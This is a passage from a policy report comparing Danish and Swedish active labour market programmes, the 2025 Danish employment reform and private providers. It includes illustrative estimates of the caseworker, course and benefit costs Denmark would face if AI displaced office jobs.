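The most direct evidence concerns benefit renewal. Insured people were more likely to enter a programme when their benefits were about to run out, and Sianesi found that those who joined around that time had some of the worst results. Regnér studied people who trained in 1989–91, after training had begun to renew benefits but largely before unemployment rose, and found that they earned less than similar people a year later. However, their earnings were measured partly during the downturn, so weak demand may have contributed.

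Course design also seems to have mattered. In 1998 the government launched an IT training programme with the Confederation of Swedish Industries. Johansson and Martinsson found that its participants were more likely to be in work six months afterwards than people who had taken traditional IT courses. Weak demand cannot explain the difference, because both groups were looking for work in the same economy, but the new programme may have attracted stronger applicants. Planning such courses with employers takes time, so it is difficult when the number of places doubles in six months.

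The effect of weak demand is harder to isolate. Regular employment fell by 13 percent between 1990 and 1994, and public employers, who had hired steadily for decades, cut jobs and did not restore them. A shortage of jobs hurts both participants and non-participants, so it does not by itself make training look useless. But in a deep recession planners could hardly tell which occupations would later lack workers, which made it hard to decide what courses to offer.

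De Luna and colleagues found that the benefits of training exceeded its costs in 2002–04. By then the economy had recovered, programmes were smaller and participation no longer renewed eligibility for unemployment benefits. The improvement would be expected under all three explanations, so it does not help to choose between them.

In both Denmark and Sweden, taking part in a programme no longer renews the right to unemployment benefits, so a new expansion should avoid the best-documented problem of the 1990s. That problem could return if a government used courses to support people whose benefits were running out, which Calmfors and colleagues advise against. The other two problems would be harder to avoid. If AI removed many office jobs at once, course providers would again have to grow quickly without knowing which jobs would last.

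Calmfors and colleagues recommend keeping training fairly small in a deep recession. That advice applies only partly to job loss caused by AI, because some occupations may be short of workers even while office jobs disappear. Training for those occupations could expand if there are enough teachers and workplaces. Even the Knowledge Lift, which used existing municipal schools, drew teachers away from other pupils.

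### What Denmark and Sweden spend now

Denmark spent about 2 percent of GDP on active programmes around 2019 and another 1.1 percent on unemployment benefits and similar payments, according to Kreiner and Svarer. Every other OECD country spent much less on active programmes, including Sweden, which had once been the leader. LO's *Aktiv arbetsmarknadspolitik* puts Sweden's active spending at nearly 2 percent of GDP in 1985, when few Swedes were unemployed, and at an average of 1.1 percent in 1996–99.

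Denmark is now cutting back too. The 2025 reform agreement reduces annual spending by DKK 0.96 billion in 2026 and by DKK 2.7 billion from 2030. In his slides *The "Danish model"*, Flemming Larsen, a political scientist at Aalborg University, puts the cut at about a quarter of the budget (Larsen), which implies a budget of roughly DKK 11 billion. Two percent of Danish GDP would be more than DKK 40 billion, so Larsen's figure presumably leaves out large items such as long-term subsidised jobs.

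Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Økonomiske konsekvenser ved Aftale om reform af beskæftigelsesindsatsen* (2025), the official costing, divides the permanent saving as follows:

| Type of spending | Annual saving from the reform |
|---|---|
| Running the employment services | DKK 1.13 billion |
| Guidance, short courses, mentoring and similar help | DKK 1.34 billion |
| Other, including benefits and central administration | DKK 0.26 billion |

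Much of the saving comes from abolishing special programmes for people with health or social problems. The new rules on meetings save only about DKK 40 million a year. A displaced claims handler may be more affected by a separate saving of DKK 690 million, which comes from running the job centres more cheaply and providing less guidance, upskilling and mentoring.

The agreement does protect one kind of retraining. Some unemployed people have a right to take a vocational programme from an approved list while receiving 110 percent of their normal benefits, and the list will grow to cover 35 percent of all activity in Danish vocational education. But the reform abolishes a separate fund of about DKK 40 million a year for similar courses.

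### Reorganising the Danish job centres

Danish municipalities no longer have to run a job centre. They can, for example, move employment services into a department that also handles social and health services, as long as employers still have one clear point of contact. The state will judge municipalities less by whether they followed procedures and more by how many people find work or start education.

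The case for simplification is strong. According to the agreement, Danes attended more than 2.4 million meetings a year, and caseworkers spent as long recording the meetings as holding them. If a meeting and its paperwork each take half an hour, cutting the paperwork to 15 minutes would let the same caseworker hold a third more meetings. The reform instead removes about half a million meetings and uses much of the gain to reduce spending.

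That choice is reasonable when unemployment is low, but it leaves less spare capacity for a sudden shock. Larsen lists as a major concern about the Danish model how the cuts would affect it if unemployment rises. Municipalities could hire again, but new caseworkers would need time to learn which local employers were recruiting. Böhlmark notes that some caseworkers get markedly more people out of unemployment than others, apparently partly because they meet jobseekers more often. The state has set aside DKK 120 million for 2026–28 to train caseworkers and managers, according to Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Endelig aftale med Kommunernes Landsforening om udmøntning af beskæftigelsesreformen*.

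The reform takes effect in stages during 2026 and 2027, and a sharp rise in unemployment would be especially hard to handle during that time. The OECD's *Reforms of Active Labour Market Policies to Meet Evolving Labour Market Needs* (2026) warns that major reorganisations can disrupt services for several years before the benefits appear. Finland moved its employment services to municipalities in January 2025, more than three years after deciding to do so, and some municipalities still lacked the staff and money to deliver them in the first year.

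### Sweden's experience with private providers

Sweden tried to make its system more flexible by paying private firms to help job seekers. It expanded this approach in 2019, then scaled it back in 2025. The OECD lists Sweden among the countries that cut back after concerns about cost, fragmented services or limited results.

Little is known about how the change affected job seekers, and Böhlmark still lists the effects of privatisation among the gaps in knowledge. The closest randomised evidence on office workers comes from the Danish trial with university graduates, in which private firms cost more than municipal job centres and got no more people into work. The OECD finds that contracting out can work, but only if the state holds providers to account, pays for results and shares data with them.

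Private firms could in principle help in a sudden shock, because a government can sign contracts faster than it can build new offices. But payment by results becomes a problem when vacancies disappear. In the graduate trial, three-quarters of the fee depended on success, so a firm that placed 60 percent of its clients would earn 70 percent of the maximum. If its success rate fell to 30 percent because employers had stopped hiring, it would earn 47.5 percent, about a third less per client. It might then have to dismiss advisers just as more people needed them. A contract for emergencies would therefore need a larger fixed payment.

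Denmark's reform includes two trials that expand the role of private providers and insurance funds. The trials will cost about DKK 140 million a year from 2027 to 2029. If unemployment rises during the trials, they may show how well each type of provider copes.

### How much capacity Denmark might need

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that AI eliminates 0.5, 1 or 2 percent of Denmark's roughly 3 million jobs each year, on top of normal job losses. At the highest rate, 60,000 people a year would be displaced, equal to about a tenth of the workers whom the IMF paper on Denmark classed as at risk. The other assumptions are:

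- **Unemployment:** everyone who is displaced registers as unemployed and spends six months on the normal maximum benefit of DKK 22,041 a month.
- **Caseworkers:** each takes on 118 job seekers a year, the average in one Danish study, and costs an assumed DKK 600,000 a year including overheads.
- **Courses:** 39 percent of job seekers take courses lasting 52 days in total and costing DKK 23,000, as in the study by Humlum and colleagues.

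The number of extra caseworkers is the number of displaced workers divided by 118. The number of course places in use at any one time is the number of people sent on courses multiplied by 52/365.

| Each year | 0.5% of jobs | 1% of jobs | 2% of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | 15,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Extra caseworkers | 127 | 254 | 508 |
| People sent on courses | 5,850 | 11,700 | 23,400 |
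| Course places in use at any one time | 830 | 1,670 | 3,330 |
| Cost of caseworkers and courses | DKK 0.2 billion | DKK 0.4 billion | DKK 0.8 billion |
| Cost of benefits | DKK 2.0 billion | DKK 4.0 billion | DKK 7.9 billion |

Even at the highest rate, caseworkers and courses cost less than a third of what the Danish reform saves. Benefits cost more than nine times as much as caseworkers and courses.

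Hiring also looks manageable if the job losses are spread over the year. DKNyt's *Jobreform* reports that the employment minister referred to just over 3,000 job-centre staff. Adding 508 caseworkers would increase that number by about 17 percent. The headcount looks low for a service that can save DKK 1.13 billion a year in running costs, so the true percentage may be smaller. But if a year's 30,000 job losses all came in one quarter, Denmark would temporarily need about 1,000 extra caseworkers, instead of the 254 needed if the losses were spread over the year.

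The next table starts from the middle rate, with 30,000 displaced workers a year, and changes one assumption at a time to show which ones matter most.

| Change | Extra caseworkers | Course places in use | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 254 | 1,670 | DKK 4.4 billion |
| Half find a new job before their notice ends | 127 | 830 | DKK 2.2 billion |
| Each caseworker takes half as many people | 508 | 1,670 | DKK 4.5 billion |
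| Everyone takes a short course | 254 | 4,270 | DKK 4.8 billion |
| A quarter also retrain for a year on benefits, with tuition of DKK 70,000 | 254 | 9,170 | DKK 6.9 billion |
| People are unemployed for a year instead of six months | 508 | 1,670 | DKK 8.5 billion |

For a given rate of job loss, the budget depends most on how long people stay unemployed. That depends mostly on whether other employers are hiring, which the employment service can't control. Halving caseloads adds only about 3 percent to the total cost. It would pay for itself if it shortened the average period of unemployment by about a week, provided that participants did not take jobs that other people would otherwise have got.

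The number of places needed depends most on course length. If a quarter of displaced workers retrained for a year, Denmark would need more than five times as many places as in the basic case. Many of these places would be in fields such as nursing, where students also need supervised work placements, so Denmark could not add them quickly just by spending more.

The calculation leaves out graduates whom employers never hire, and it treats each year separately. At the highest rate, if people stayed unemployed for the full two years of benefits, 120,000 would eventually be claiming at the same time. That is still fewer than the roughly 150,000 who would be in programmes if Denmark enrolled the same share of its workforce as Sweden did in the mid-1990s.

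### Paying for support when wages disappear

Job losses also reduce the taxes that pay for benefits and programmes. Danish taxes amount to 46 percent of GDP, and wages are an important source. Suppose the state takes 40 percent of both wages and benefits in tax, and the Copenhagen claims handler earned DKK 40,000 a month. While she was working, she paid DKK 16,000 a month in tax. Once she is unemployed, the state pays her DKK 22,041 a month and gets DKK 8,816 back in tax. Her job loss therefore costs the budget about DKK 29,000 a month, a third more than her benefits before tax.

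If AI now does her work, the state recovers some of the money through tax on profits. In the same invented example, her former employer pays a foreign AI company DKK 10,000 a month and keeps the other DKK 30,000 as profit, which the state taxes at 20 percent. The table shows the monthly effect on the budget.

| Her situation | Income tax | Tax on extra profit | Benefits paid | Net effect on the budget |
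|---|---|---|---|---|
| In her old job | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | +16,000 |
| Unemployed | 8,816 | 6,000 | 22,041 | −7,225 |
| In a payroll job at DKK 32,000 | 12,800 | 6,000 | 0 | +18,800 |

If she moves into a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the state ends up with more money than before, even though she earns less. If she remains unemployed, the tax on profits covers only a small part of the loss. The outcome would be worse if the insurer moved its profits abroad, and better if competition forced it to cut prices, because its customers would have more to spend on other things.

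A government can borrow to cover a temporary shortfall. If AI permanently shifted income from wages to profits, the government would have to tax profits, capital or consumption more heavily, or spend less. The Danish and Swedish programme evaluations do not show which of these would work best.

Funds financed by members or payrolls are more exposed to fast job loss than the state is. After the 2006 election, a new Swedish government cut subsidies to the unemployment insurance funds and charged members more if their fund had higher unemployment. Forslund and Krueger report that membership then fell rather rapidly. Charging members of office workers' funds this way during an AI shock would raise fees when they could least afford them, and some would lose their cover shortly before they needed it.

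Transition councils have a similar weakness because employers pay them a percentage of their own wage bills. An employer that cuts its payroll by a fifth pays a fifth less and sends the council more people to help. Reserves could cover a short rise in demand, but a long one would probably require a higher fee or money from the state.

### Countries with small programmes

The United States spends about 0.1 percent of GDP on active programmes, compared with Denmark's 2 percent. If American spending doubled every year, it would take more than four years to reach the Danish level. Sweden struggled to expand training at a similar pace, even though it had run a national labour market agency since 1948. A country that had to recruit caseworkers, approve course providers and build data systems at the same time would probably do worse.

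A country would not need to copy the whole Danish or Swedish system. Cash benefits can expand fastest if a system for paying them already exists. Individual meetings come next, since they need staff but no classrooms. Remote meetings worked about as well as in-person ones in the 2015 Swedish trial, so a country could serve many towns from a few offices. Subsidised jobs can also start quickly, but they may replace regular ones.

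Good vocational training takes the longest to expand, because it depends on teachers, equipment and employers who will say what they need. A country that wants to use it in an AI shock would have to start while unemployment is still low, with small courses that it can evaluate and then enlarge. It would risk paying for places that turn out not to be needed. In the Danish illustration, filling 1,670 places for a full year costs about DKK 270 million, less than two weeks of unemployment benefits for 30,000 people.
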